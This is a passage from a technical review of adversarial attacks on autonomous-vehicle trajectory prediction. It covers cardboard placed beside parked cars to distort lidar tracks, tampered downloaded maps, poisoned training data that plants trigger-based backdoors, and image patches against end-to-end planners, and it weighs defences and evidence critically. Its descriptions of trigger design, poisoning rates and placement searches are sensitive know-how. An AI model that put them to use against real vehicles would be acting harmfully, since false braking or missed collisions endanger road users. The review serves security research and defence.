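With only 100 queries, the attack changed more than half of 400 plans enough to meet Lou and colleagues' thresholds for a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. Those thresholds are low, at 2 m along the road or 1 m across it. A car that slows by 0.5 m/s² for three seconds ends up 2.25 m behind its original plan, enough to cross the first threshold, but few passengers would notice the braking. The share of plans with a dangerous manoeuvre is probably smaller.

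The attack was weaker against a predictor the attacker did not know. When Lou and colleagues planned the object placements with Trajectron++ and used them against AgentFormer, the collision rate was at most 31%. The attacker in this test still knew the detector, which the objects have to mislead first.

### Trials with a real car

Lou and colleagues also tried the attack outdoors, with a lidar-equipped test car, a parked Tesla and two A3 sheets of cardboard. They counted a trial as a success if the attack changed the planned path by more than 1 m on average.

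| Placement | Parked car on the left | Parked car on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, ego vehicle at 5 km/h | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Planned, ego vehicle at 10 km/h | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Random | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The planned placements succeeded in 18 of 20 trials, and placements from the less efficient search succeeded in 6 of 10. None of the random placements succeeded, so clutter that happens to be near a parked car is unlikely to have the same effect.

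Lou and colleagues recorded the test car's sensor data first and ran it through the driving software afterwards, so the false forecasts led to braking only in the computed plan and the car did not react. A review of sensor attacks, *SoK* (2025), credits them with the first physical demonstration against a predictor and says that it caused unnecessary hard braking.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. The experimenters planned and tested the attack with the same car, on the same stretch of road, at little more than walking pace. Moving each sheet by 10 cm reduced the successes to 3 of 5 trials, and moving it by 30 cm reduced them to 1 of 5. Shifting the ego vehicle's path by 1 m reduced them to 2 of 5 when the shift was to the left and 3 of 5 when it was to the right. All 5 trials succeeded when the sheets were rotated by up to 30 degrees.

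### Defences against misleading objects

Lou and colleagues tested four defences. The collision rate without any defence was 40%. That figure seems to come from attacks limited to 100 queries, so it is unclear how well the defences would work against the version with a 63% collision rate.

They designed the first themselves, after noticing that the parked car's measured heading often jumped in ways no car could turn. A car with wheelbase $L_w$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$, moving at speed *v*, can change its heading during a time Δ*t* by at most

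$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan(\theta_{\max})}{L_w}$$

If at least two changes in heading exceed this limit, the check raises an alarm and replaces the suspect states with ones calculated from earlier measurements. It detected 178 of 400 attacks (44.5%) and cut the collision rate from 40% to 25%.

A stationary car's turning limit should be zero, but the attack raises it if the software estimates the car's speed, *v*, from the tracked positions. With the wheelbase and steering angle that Lou and colleagues chose, a false sideways movement of 0.5 m allows a turn of about 18 degrees. They don't report how often the check raises an alarm when there is no attack. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about the check and looks for placements that leave the heading unchanged.

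An existing method, PercepGuard, detected only 4 of the 400 attacks. It flags objects whose motion does not match their type, such as a "person" who moves like a car, but a parked car that seems to pull out still moves like a car.

Retraining Trajectron++ on attacked examples lowered the collision rate from 40% to 35% and raised the final error on clean scenes from 2.18 m to 2.22 m. The most effective defence was to run the detector five times with random parts switched off, which makes it harder for an attacker to plan the distortion of the box. This cut the collision rate to 18%, but the extra computation makes it hard to use in real time.

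### Keeping the false forecast going

The attack weakens soon after the ego vehicle passes the chosen point, because the altered measurement is no longer the latest and so has less influence. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle may resume driving after it brakes.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the attack's effect last. At each of five successive moments, they compute the most harmful change to the latest state, then join the five changes into a sequence. They then search for object placements that reproduce the whole sequence, using a particle swarm, the method Zhang and colleagues used for moving cars. The search treats each object as a single point so that its size and angle matter less when the attacker sets it up.

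Yu and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same detector, tracker, predictor and planner as Lou and colleagues. The collision rate was 64% for the new attack and 42% for the old one. Averaged over four successive moments, the rates were 53% and 26%. The new attack changed the ego vehicle's plan by an average of 2.4 m, compared with 1.2 m for the old one. The old attack's collision rate was 63% in its own paper, but this test used different scenes and a smaller search, so only comparisons within one experiment are useful.

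Even there, chance probably plays a large part. The gap between 64% and 42% is only 11 scenes. When Yu and colleagues varied the size of the swarm, the collision rate was 64% with 10 particles, 44% with 15 and 68% with 20. Going from 10 to 15 particles should not make the attack so much worse, and at 44% the new attack is barely ahead of the old one's 42%. The results over four moments are more convincing, because the new attack was ahead at all four.

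The longer attack also seems less sensitive to the ego vehicle's exact position. When Yu and colleagues tested both attacks with the ego vehicle up to 1 m from the planned point, the longer attack's collision rate stayed between 50% and 72%, compared with 12% to 48% for the older attack.

This could matter a great deal at normal speeds, because the lidar on Lou and colleagues' test car scans ten times a second. At 5 km/h, the car moves 14 cm between scans, so one scan always happens close to the chosen point. At 50 km/h, it moves 1.4 m, and the nearest scan may be 0.7 m away. At a distance of 0.6 m, the older attack's collision rate was 18% and the newer one's was 50%. The physical trials at 5 and 10 km/h are therefore weak evidence of how the single-point attack would perform in ordinary traffic. Yu and colleagues ran no trials with a real car.

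Their method has no clear advantage over the older attack when the predictor is unknown. When placements planned on Trajectron++ were tested against AgentFormer, its collision rate was 26%, compared with 28% for the older attack, although it changed the ego vehicle's plan slightly more.

Attackers can also shift a car's apparent position by sending false data. Some experimental systems let vehicles share sensor data, and *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack through such a system. The false data can make a car in the next lane seem to cut in, so that the victim brakes hard. It can also make a car that is in the way seem to keep its distance, which is a false negative collision and potentially more dangerous. The attacker plans the false positions on a substitute predictor, without knowing the victim's. The attack needs no roadside setup, but it works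 only on vehicles that accept data from others.

### Altering the map

Zhang and colleagues recommended maps as an extra input because an attacker who controls one car cannot change them. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can change the map. They assumed that the ego vehicle regularly downloads its map from a server the attacker can access.

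Predictors use maps in two main formats, and the attack differs between them. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer use a top-down binary image with a separate layer for each type of map feature. PGP and LaPred use a list of points along the centre of each lane.

The white-box attack again uses projected gradient descent, but it alters the values in the map instead of a car's positions. It runs for 100 iterations to maximise the sum of ADE and FDE. Each pixel can change by at most 3% of the difference between its two permitted values, and each lane point can move by at most 1.0 in map coordinates, presumably one metre.

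A 3% change to a pixel is easy to undo by rounding to the nearest permitted value. Zheng and colleagues therefore also tried a version of the attack that completely switches up to 50 pixels in a 100 by 100 image.

Their black-box attack uses a particle swarm and needs only the forecasts that the predictor returns. An image has too many pixels for a swarm to search one by one, so the swarm chooses the position, size and angle of two rectangular patches. For lane points it searches the shifts directly. The table gives the ADE in metres:

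| Predictor | Map format | No attack | White-box, small changes | White-box, 50 pixels | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | image | 2.37 | 4.43 | 3.45 | 2.71 |
| AgentFormer | image | 1.45 | 2.59 | 2.31 | 1.70 |
| PGP | lane points | 0.94 | 1.61 | n/a | 1.26 |
| LaPred | lane points | 1.22 | 1.73 | n/a | 1.41 |

These errors are for the best of ten forecasts, so the results are more serious than they look. The attack had to push all ten away from the true path. In one example, Trajectron++ correctly forecast a left turn with the original map but forecast a turn in the wrong direction with the altered one. In another, PGP forecast a lane change that did not happen.

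The black-box attack was much weaker, with rises of 14% to 34%. Particle swarm optimization had nearly matched the gradient-based attack when altering a single car's positions, but a map has far more values to search. For images, the swarm was also restricted to patches and ran for only 30 rounds.

The largest practical problem is timing. Zheng and colleagues compute each altered map for one road user at one moment, using that user's recent path and recorded future path, but a map on a server has to be ready before anyone arrives. They did not test whether a single altered map would mislead the predictor about other cars, or about the same car a second later, so the errors in the table are closer to a worst case than to what an attacker could expect.

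They also tested two simple defences on ten scenes. For image maps, a filter that removes features smaller than three by three pixels reduced Trajectron++'s error from 2.05 m to 1.32 m, almost its clean error of 1.31 m. The published figures are for faint pixel changes, which are the easiest to remove. A solid patch of five by five pixels fits within the attacker's limit of 50 and would pass through the filter unchanged.

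Smoothing the lane points helped less, reducing PGP's error from 1.35 m to 1.12 m, compared with 0.80 m on clean maps. A related experiment suggests why smoothing helps. LaPred's first layer blends neighbouring points, and when Zheng and colleagues removed it and retrained the model, the attack raised the ADE by 108% instead of 55%.

If a car builds its own map, an attacker may be able to corrupt it without access to a map server. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, studied models that build a map from camera images while driving. These models tend to draw the two sides of a road as mirror images, so at a fork they may draw a straight edge where the road branches off. A flashlight or a printed patch at the roadside made this mistake more likely. On the nuScenes dataset, up to 44% of the targeted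 routes became unreachable on the resulting map, and up to 27% of planned paths hit the real edge of the road. The attack also produced false maps in tests with a car at five real locations. The study measured effects on the map and the car's own route, but not on forecasts for other road users, which would depend on the same map.

### Planting a backdoor in the training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a predictor by adding training examples that link a trigger, such as a particular manoeuvre by a nearby car, to a false future trajectory. The predictor then behaves normally until the trigger appears.

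*Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) compared several triggers for AutoBot on nuScenes. A car in a fixed position, 25 m ahead of or behind the target, was a poor trigger because ordinary traffic often puts a car there. The model could not distinguish poisoned scenes from ordinary ones, and its errors on clean data rose. Braking alone, at a random position, was also hard for the model to learn. Combining braking with a fixed position worked well, and poisoning 5% of the training data was enough.

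One car can perform the trigger that changes the forecast for another. An attacker can brake behind a car and make the predictor forecast that the car in front will brake or turn right, although drivers normally have little influence on the car ahead. With the trigger present, the average distance between the forecast and true paths rose from 3.5 m to 6.7 m for false braking and to 4.6 m for a false turn. The attacker needs only an ordinary manoeuvre and doesn't have to follow a precise path.

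Someone who inspects the data may notice the false futures in this attack, especially any that leave the road. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023) disguise the false futures by changing the map. If the false future is a left turn, they also bend the lanes in the training example to the left, so that the turn looks like normal driving.

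The bends serve a second purpose. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, and the attacker wants the poisoned data to push them towards the false forecast. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues choose the bends to minimise

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{att}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{att}}\rVert}$$

where $g_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient from ordinary training on the poisoned data and $g_{\text{att}}$ is the gradient that would teach the model the false forecast directly. The expression is zero when the two point the same way, so that the victim's normal training installs the backdoor. The attacker calculates both gradients on a model of their own and doesn't need to know the victim's. The trigger is an altered path of the car closest to the ego vehicle, and they say that it is not directly visible in the training data.

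With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 74% to 91% of cases, depending on the models. An attack counted as successful if the trigger made the average error at least 1 m larger than that of a clean model on the same input. This criterion doesn't measure whether the forecast followed the path the attacker wanted.

The backdoor's effect on accuracy with clean inputs varied a lot between predictors. HiVT had an ADE of 0.66 m on Argoverse without poisoning. With the backdoor, it had 0.75 m on clean inputs and 3.67 m with the trigger. mmTransformer's ADE on clean inputs rose from 0.70 m to between 1.39 m and 1.56 m. Its developers would surely notice that the error had roughly doubled, so the attack is much easier to detect in some models than in others.

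The results for stronger versions of the attack are unreliable. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report success rates for one to four trigger cars, and separately for poisoning 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data. The two sets of figures are identical to two decimal places for all four models. The two experiments should share a starting point, which would explain four of the sixteen matches, but the other twelve cannot all be coincidence, so at least one set is probably wrong.

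In 2025, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues published a journal version of their backdoor study, *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction Models With Backdoors*. According to its abstract, this version adds a newer predictor, Wayformer, and the Argoverse 2 dataset, and poisoning 5% of the training data is still enough to implant a backdoor.

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) targets end-to-end driving models using triggers that involve several cars at once. If the trigger were a single car overtaking, the ego vehicle would brake every time anyone overtook it, and people would soon notice the backdoor.

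*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks models that generate video of the next few moments on the road. Its poisoned examples show an oncoming delivery rider in the first four frames and an empty road in the next four, so the model learns to leave the rider out of the video it generates. The attacker adds the rider to the first four frames and leaves the next four as they were recorded, so those later frames show no signs of tampering.

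### Finding the poisoned examples

Messaoud and colleagues tested several defences in 2023. False turns raised the share of off-road paths from 5% to 9% when 10% of the data was poisoned, so checking for such paths exposed them. This check did nothing against false braking, because a braking car stays in its lane. Hiding parts of the input during training weakened the backdoor at 10% poisoning, but much less at 30%.

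Their most promising idea was to group similar future paths and have a person inspect a few from each group. If a share *q* of a group is poisoned, a sample of *n* examples will miss all the poisoned ones with probability $(1-q)^n$. With half of the group poisoned, seven examples bring this probability below 1%. They conclude that a person would have to inspect fewer than 200 of about 9,000 examples, even if 5% were poisoned. But they calculated the sample sizes from the true share of poisoned examples in each group, which a real defender would not know. The person would also have to recognise a poisoned example on sight, which could be hard because cars often brake for no visible reason in normal traffic.

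Disguised examples would be even harder to find by inspection. In Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' tests on HiVT, a defence that clips unusually large training gradients and adds noise lowered the attack's success rate only from 91.1% to 88.5%. Smoothing the training paths lowered it to 88.4% and made an unpoisoned model 18% less accurate, according to the supplement to their paper, *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2024). Clean and poisoned examples also had similar internal representations in AgentFormer, so searching those representations for a suspicious cluster would not have found the poisoned ones. In a 2025 study, Messaoud and colleagues instead used a defence that ignores any road user to which the predictor gives unusually high attention. They reported that this blocks the triggers without reducing accuracy on clean data.

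### What each route demands of the attacker

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Vehicles at risk | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a set path | a car near the ego vehicle | one at a time | driving software in a simulator |
| Objects by a parked car | the roadside, and the ego vehicle's detector, tracker and predictor | those that pass the spot | real lidar recordings, processed afterwards |
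| Downloaded map | the map server, and the predictor or its forecasts | those that download the map | recorded scenes |
| Training data | about 5% of the training set, and a car to perform the trigger | those with the poisoned model | recorded scenes |

Of these routes, placing objects requires the least computer access on the day of the attack and is the only one with evidence from real sensors. It also requires the most knowledge of the ego vehicle's software, because the distortion has to pass through the detector and the tracker before it reaches the predictor. An attacker without that knowledge would have to rely on an attack developed against other software also working on the target. The transfer rates measured so far, 26% to 31%, come from tests in which only the predictor was unfamiliar to the attacker.

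An attacker can affect far more vehicles through a map or a training set than through an object, but must first break in or supply the data. An attacker with write access to a company's map server could do more damage with less effort by deleting a lane or a stop line than by making subtle changes that confuse a predictor. However, the subtle changes might go unnoticed for longer.

A 5% poisoning rate is about 1,600 examples in nuScenes and 10,000 in Argoverse. An outsider could hardly add that many to a company's own recordings by driving past its cars. The risk is greater where developers train on public datasets or buy data from others. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that an attacker who could see only half of the Argoverse training data succeeded against HiVT in 86% of cases, compared with 91% for one who could see all of it.

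## What does the automated vehicle do when its forecast is wrong?

A wrong forecast causes harm only if it makes the ego vehicle do something it shouldn't or keeps it from doing something it should. In the earlier two-lane example, suppose both cars are travelling at 10 m/s and the predictor wrongly expects the car on the right to move into the left lane. The forecast error in metres is the same whether that car is 5 m or 40 m ahead. At 5 m, the ego vehicle has to brake to make room for it, while at 40 m there is already enough room and the ego vehicle can carry on as before.

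### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) proposed planning-aware metrics, which count an error more heavily if the ego vehicle's plan is sensitive to it. They rejected the obvious method of comparing the plan a planner makes from the forecast with the one it makes from the true future, because the result would depend on the planner, and a good planner may handle errors that a poor one can't.

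They use a cost function *c* instead, a formula that gives good driving a low value and bad driving a high one. It penalises drifting from the centre of the lane, harsh steering or acceleration, and closeness to other road users, both where they are now and where the predictor expects them to be. Ivanovic and Pavone fitted the weight of each penalty to human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes. The sensitivity $g_a$ is the size of the gradient of *c* with respect to the forecast for road user *a*, or roughly how much the cost changes when that forecast moves by a metre. If $E_a$ is the error for road user *a*, the planning-aware error for *N* road users is

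$$E_{\text{plan}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} w_a E_a, \qquad \text{for example with } w_a = 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_b g_b}$$

In one simulated example, another car approaches head-on, and two forecasts of its path have the same ADE and FDE. The forecast that veers into the ego vehicle's path has a sensitivity of 0.90, and the one that veers away has a sensitivity of 0.21. In this example, only sensitivity above the true path's 0.57 adds to the weight, so the weights are 1.33 and 1, and the dangerous forecast counts a third more than the harmless one. (Ivanovic and Pavone give the difference as 25%, which is how much less the harmless one counts.) That is a small difference when one forecast would make the ego vehicle swerve and the other would cause no reaction, so the metric is better at ranking forecasts than at measuring danger.

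Its penalty for closeness is a bell-shaped curve, which is flat at its peak. The most important forecasts, those that put another car exactly on top of the ego vehicle, therefore get almost no gradient from that penalty.

Cao and colleagues evaluated AdvDO with planning-aware metrics, and the attack looked less harmful than it did under plain metrics. The table gives the weighted ADE in metres and the increase in miss rate in percentage points.

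| Predictor | Weighted ADE, no attack | Weighted ADE, AdvDO | Increase in plain miss rate | Increase in weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, with map | 1.38 | 2.05 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 1.46 | 2.24 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Trajectron++, with map | 1.42 | 2.11 | 22.1 | 11.3 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 1.76 | 2.46 | 35.7 | 10.3 |

The gap is widest for Trajectron++ without a map. The attack raised its plain miss rate by 35.7 points but its weighted miss rate by only 10.3, so many of the extra misses were probably in forecasts that hardly affected the plan.

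Only the increases are safe to compare. The weights that Ivanovic and Pavone suggest are never below 1, so a weighted error should be at least as large as the plain error for the same road users. Cao and colleagues' weighted errors are smaller than their plain ones, so they must have scaled the weights differently or averaged over different road users. Their weighted off-road rates, however, are three to five times the plain rates even without an attack.

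AdvDO maximises the unweighted forecast error. Since the cost function is differentiable, an attacker could use the same gradient method to maximise the weighted error instead. This would probably disturb the vehicle's plan more, but Cao and colleagues did not test it.

### Braking for a car that drives straight on

Zhang and colleagues traced one attack through to the planner's response. In a scene from Apolloscape, the adversarial vehicle drove alongside the ego vehicle. Without the attack, GRIP++ forecast its path accurately, with an average leftward deviation of 0.18 m. The attack, which could move each position by up to 0.5 m and had to keep the forecasts wrong for three seconds, raised the deviation to 1.27 m. In the first three forecasts, the adversarial vehicle's predicted path crossed the ego vehicle's, so it seemed to be cutting in when it was driving straight.

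Zhang and colleagues worked out the response from planning logic like that in Baidu Apollo's open-source code, which tries to stop the ego vehicle before the point where the paths cross. At speed *v*, with the crossing point a distance *d* ahead, this requires a deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The resulting deceleration was 12 m/s², more than the software's own limit for normal driving. A car travelling at 10 m/s would have to brake that hard to stop at a crossing point 4.2 m ahead. This deceleration exceeds the acceleration of gravity, and ordinary tyres usually can't deliver it, so a real car would brake as hard as it could and still overshoot the point. There is nothing there to hit, so the danger comes from the traffic behind. The false lane change appeared in three forecasts half a second apart, and braking at 8 m/s² for one second slows a car by 29 km/h.

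In the same scene, the required braking was only loosely related to the forecast error. With a predictor retrained to resist the attack, the deviation fell by 28%, to 0.91 m, but the required deceleration fell by half, to 6 m/s². By the formula, the crossing point must have been twice as far away. A predicted path that drifts sideways a little more slowly crosses the ego vehicle's path much further down the road.

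Zhang and colleagues also faked braking. The adversarial vehicle was about 10 m in front of the ego vehicle and drove at an almost constant speed until the attack made it fluctuate. With a bound of 1 m, the attack raised the average rearward deviation from 0.22 m to 2.99 m. One forecast path shrank to half its length, and the planning logic slowed the ego vehicle to avoid a collision. How hard it would have to brake depends on the gap between the cars.

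In these cases the vehicle's response is calculated from the forecast. The reproduction on Baidu Apollo 6.0 came closer to testing a complete system, because the simulated ego vehicle did brake. Zhang and colleagues describe only one scenario and don't report how hard the vehicle braked.

### Two planners in 150 scenes

Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO on a larger scale, with two planners in 150 nuScenes scenes. One planner follows rules and keeps to the centre of its lane. The other samples paths that follow the shape of the road and uses model-predictive control, which optimises the vehicle's motion over the next few seconds. In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle followed one six-second plan to the end. In the closed-loop test, it replanned every half second, and the attack had to distort six consecutive forecasts.

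| Planner | Test | Collisions | Scenes in which the ego vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | open loop | 26 | none |
| Rule-based | closed loop | 12 | none |
| Model-predictive | open loop | 10 | 43 |
| Model-predictive | closed loop | 7 | 23 |

The rule-based planner collided more often because it could not dodge oncoming cars, but it never left the road because its rules do not allow that. The model-predictive planner could steer around other cars, but it drove off the road in 43 scenes in the open-loop test. The rule-based planner failed in 26 scenes in total, so the model-predictive planner was not the safer of the two, even though it collided less often.

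Replanning limits how long the ego vehicle acts on any one mistake. Suppose a false forecast makes the ego vehicle move sideways at 0.5 m/s. Over six seconds it moves 3 m, most of a lane width. Over half a second it moves only 25 cm before a new forecast can correct the plan. The attack is also harder in closed loop, because the attacker has to cause errors in several forecasts with one path. Both effects should reduce the number of crashes, and the test does not separate them. For the model-predictive planner, the number of scenes with a collision differs by only three, which could easily be due to chance.

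Cao and colleagues don't report how often the planners crashed or left the road without an attack. This is a serious omission, because a planner that left the road in 43 scenes under attack may well have left it in some of those scenes without the attack.

The other road users also followed their recorded paths and could not react. In one published example, the false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and a car hits it from behind. A real driver might have braked in time. Replaying recorded paths can also hide danger, since a real driver might swerve into another lane to avoid the stopped vehicle and hit someone else.

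### False alarms and missed collisions

When the automated vehicle brakes for a collision it has wrongly forecast, the harm depends on the gap to the car behind. If both cars can brake equally hard, that gap must be at least as long as the distance the following driver covers before reacting. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 21 m. On an empty road, the same false alarm causes the passengers some discomfort.

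A false negative, in which the forecast misses a coming collision, takes away the ego vehicle's time to respond. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the adversarial vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane, but the attack makes the forecast show it going straight. Information about the lane change reaches the planner 2.5 seconds late. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle covers 35 m in that time, while braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes only 12 m. This attack may therefore have been the most dangerous, even though it increased the average deviation the least. The deviation doubled from 0.61 m to 1.22 m, whereas it rose sevenfold in the false lane change and almost fourteenfold in the fake braking.

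Even when the forecast is wrong, the ego vehicle's sensors still show where the other car is, and a planner can react to its current position. In the cost function that Ivanovic and Pavone fitted to human driving, the penalty for current proximity to another road user has a weight of 11.9, while the penalty for predicted proximity has a weight of 0.24. A planner with these weights would respond strongly once the other car came near. This would help most when the adversarial vehicle drifts across slowly, and least when the danger develops within about a second, as in the false negative attack by Schumann and colleagues.

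A single missed collision is probably worse than a single false alarm. But to cause a missed collision, the attacker has to drive into the ego vehicle's path and risk being in the crash, which leaves little doubt about who caused it. An attacker who wants a false alarm can stay in lane, avoid contact and drive away. The experimental evidence for false alarms is also broader. Lou and colleagues changed a vehicle's plans with cardboard placed beside a parked car, although Schumann and colleagues could hardly produce any false alarms in their simulated left turns.

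### When one network forecasts and plans

An end-to-end driving network takes in camera images and outputs a plan, but forecasting may still be a stage inside it. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) divides one such network, UniAD, into modules for tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning, but finds no clear division in another, VAD. An attacker can try to mislead these networks through the images or the behaviour of another car.

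DERAIL, the attack in *Off the Rails*, uses the images and assumes white-box access. Each of its four target planners uses a network to score a fixed list of candidate paths, then returns the highest-scoring path without a further safety check. The scores are often close, so the attacker only needs to raise an unsafe path's score slightly above the safe one's.

DERAIL changes each pixel in the front camera's image by at most 8/255 of its range. This raised the DiffusionDrive planner's rate of at-fault collisions from 1% to 38%. For the other three planners, the rate rose from 8–11% to 26–51%. As in Cao and colleagues' tests, the surrounding traffic did not react to the ego vehicle.

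The collision rate depended heavily on the attack's objective, and again the largest error did not cause the most collisions. DERAIL rewards paths that rush forward, leave the lane or brake abruptly. When another attack on the same camera view maximised the distortion of the network's internal features, DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1%. A third attack maximised the training loss, and the rate reached 21%.

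Changing individual pixels requires access to the camera feed. *Off the Rails* also tests a more practical attack, a simulated patch that is placed on another vehicle and has to work in every scene. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%. The other planners' collision rates rose less, from 2.6% to 9.1%, from 0.7% to 2.9% and from 9.3% to 10.7%.

Even when an attack misleads the network, other software may keep the vehicle on course. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used patches in the CARLA simulator to attack three complete driving agents, each with its original controllers and rules. Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three agents, but those designed to steer it out of its lane initially failed, even though they changed the model's planned direction.

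Two of the agents, TCP and NEAT, compare the model's path with the next GPS point on the route and follow the GPS point if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the vehicle left its lane. NEAT kept to its turn even without the rule, probably because of the controller that converts the path into steering. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

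Li and colleagues warn in their survey of embodied AI that a weakness in one layer of a system can spread to the layers that depend on it. The CARLA tests show that a later layer can also block an error. But the GPS rule protects only against false steering, because a vehicle that stops is still on its route. False braking is therefore likely to get past more safeguards than false steering. The evidence for this is limited, as Wong and colleagues tested only two locations in one town, with agents from 2021 and 2022.

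Attacks through another car's behaviour more closely resemble attacks on a separate predictor. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) computed such attacks on DiffusionDrive and a second planner, SparseDrive. These planners take only images as input, so a gradient attack would have to render new video at every step. The researchers avoided this by copying the planner's final stage and attaching a small network that feeds the copy the positions of the surrounding cars directly. They could then optimise the adversarial vehicle's acceleration and steering with gradients, much as AdvDO does, and render only the finished scenes.

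The aim differs from AdvDO's because the adversarial vehicle actually threatens a collision and the ego vehicle should react. Seyam and colleagues discarded 15% of the attacks because no path would have kept the ego vehicle 4 m clear after a one-second delay.

Seyam and colleagues had first examined how the two planners fail in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions, the network had detected the other vehicle, and the researchers class these as planning failures. That class covers every failure after detection, so it would include cases where the network wrongly expected the other vehicle to stop or turn away. The 95.9% figure therefore does not separate bad forecasts from bad responses to good forecasts. Retraining only the final stage on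 50 attack scenes reduced the collision rates to 12.2% and 19.2%, which supports the view that the main weakness came after detection.

Collision rates vary widely with the test. *FocalAD* (2025) reports that its planner's collision rate rose from 0.09% on ordinary nuScenes scenes to 0.97% on adversarial ones. The adversarial rate was 41.9% lower than DiffusionDrive's, which implies a rate of about 1.7% for DiffusionDrive, compared with 37.5% on NeuroNCAP. NeuroNCAP's scenarios are harder, and the ego vehicle has to drive its own plan, so its earlier decisions affect the situations it faces later. This difference does not contradict Cao and colleagues' finding that replanning reduced collisions, because they tested with and without replanning on the same scenes.

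*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tests UniAD and VAD in closed loop with and without adversarial traffic. Both scored notably worse with it, and in one illustrated case both failed only when the adversarial traffic was present. Closed-loop tests of deliberate sensor attacks are rarer. *AD$^2$* (2026) tests end-to-end agents with blurred images, electromagnetic interference and ghost objects, and describes earlier work of this kind as very limited.

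### Vehicles in commercial service

Attacks on a separate predictor matter for commercial vehicles only if those vehicles still have one. In 2021, Ivanovic and Pavone described a learned predictor followed by a planner as the typical modern design, citing safety reports from companies including Waymo, Zoox and Motional. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a move from modular to end-to-end designs, but does not report how far vehicles now on the road have made that change. *Off the Rails* names Waymo's MotionDiffuser as an example of generative planning in a commercial-grade system. However, MotionDiffuser forecasts the motion of other road users, so the example is equally consistent with a system that has a separate predictor.

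The experiments described above used simulators, recordings and test vehicles, not vehicles in commercial service. Wong and colleagues believe that no deployed system uses any of the agents they attacked. A production vehicle may have safeguards, such as TCP's GPS rule or an emergency brake that does not use forecasts, that would change the outcome even if the predictor were just as easy to mislead.

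## Can a predictor be trained to resist attacks?

Developers can attack a predictor themselves while they train it, and teach it to give the right forecast anyway. This method, called adversarial training, is the most widely used defence for image classifiers. Write θ for the predictor's parameters, *X* for the observed positions, *Y* for the recorded future, δ for a perturbation and *S* for the set of permitted perturbations. Training then looks for the parameters that make the worst permitted error as small as possible:

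$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ L_{\theta}(X+\delta,\ Y)$$

Each training step first runs a short white-box attack to estimate the maximum, then adjusts θ to reduce the error on the attacked input. The repeated attacks make training require much more computation. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues gave this as one reason for not using the method. Their other reason was that a model trained against one attack goal may stay vulnerable to attacks with other goals.

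### Why resistance costs accuracy

Suppose a developer can turn down the straight-line predictor's response to sideways motion. The sideways forecast becomes

$$p_k = s_0 + k\,w\,(s_0 - s_{-1})$$

where *w* = 1 gives the original predictor and *w* = 0 assumes that any sideways motion is about to stop. If a car drives straight and no position may move more than *d*, the worst average error over six steps is (1 + 7*w*)*d*, so training on such cars pushes *w* towards zero.

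A car that really is changing lanes, by *u* metres per step, also suffers when the predictor reacts too little. Its worst average error is

$$3.5\,(1-w)\,u + (1+7w)\,d$$

Raising *w* reduces this error only if *u* is greater than 2*d*. With a bound of 0.2 m and two positions per second, the threshold is a sideways speed of 0.8 m/s, roughly the pace of an unhurried lane change. With a bound of 1 m, it is 4 m/s, which would carry a car across a lane in under a second. Nobody changes lanes that fast, so training the predictor against the 1 m attack sets *w* to zero and makes it predict that every lane change will stop immediately. For a car drifting at 0.8 m/s with no attack, the average error rises from zero to 1.4 m.

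A neural network can also use the map, older positions and neighbouring cars, so its trade-off between accuracy and robustness is less severe. But adversarial training increased the error on unperturbed inputs in every experiment described below.

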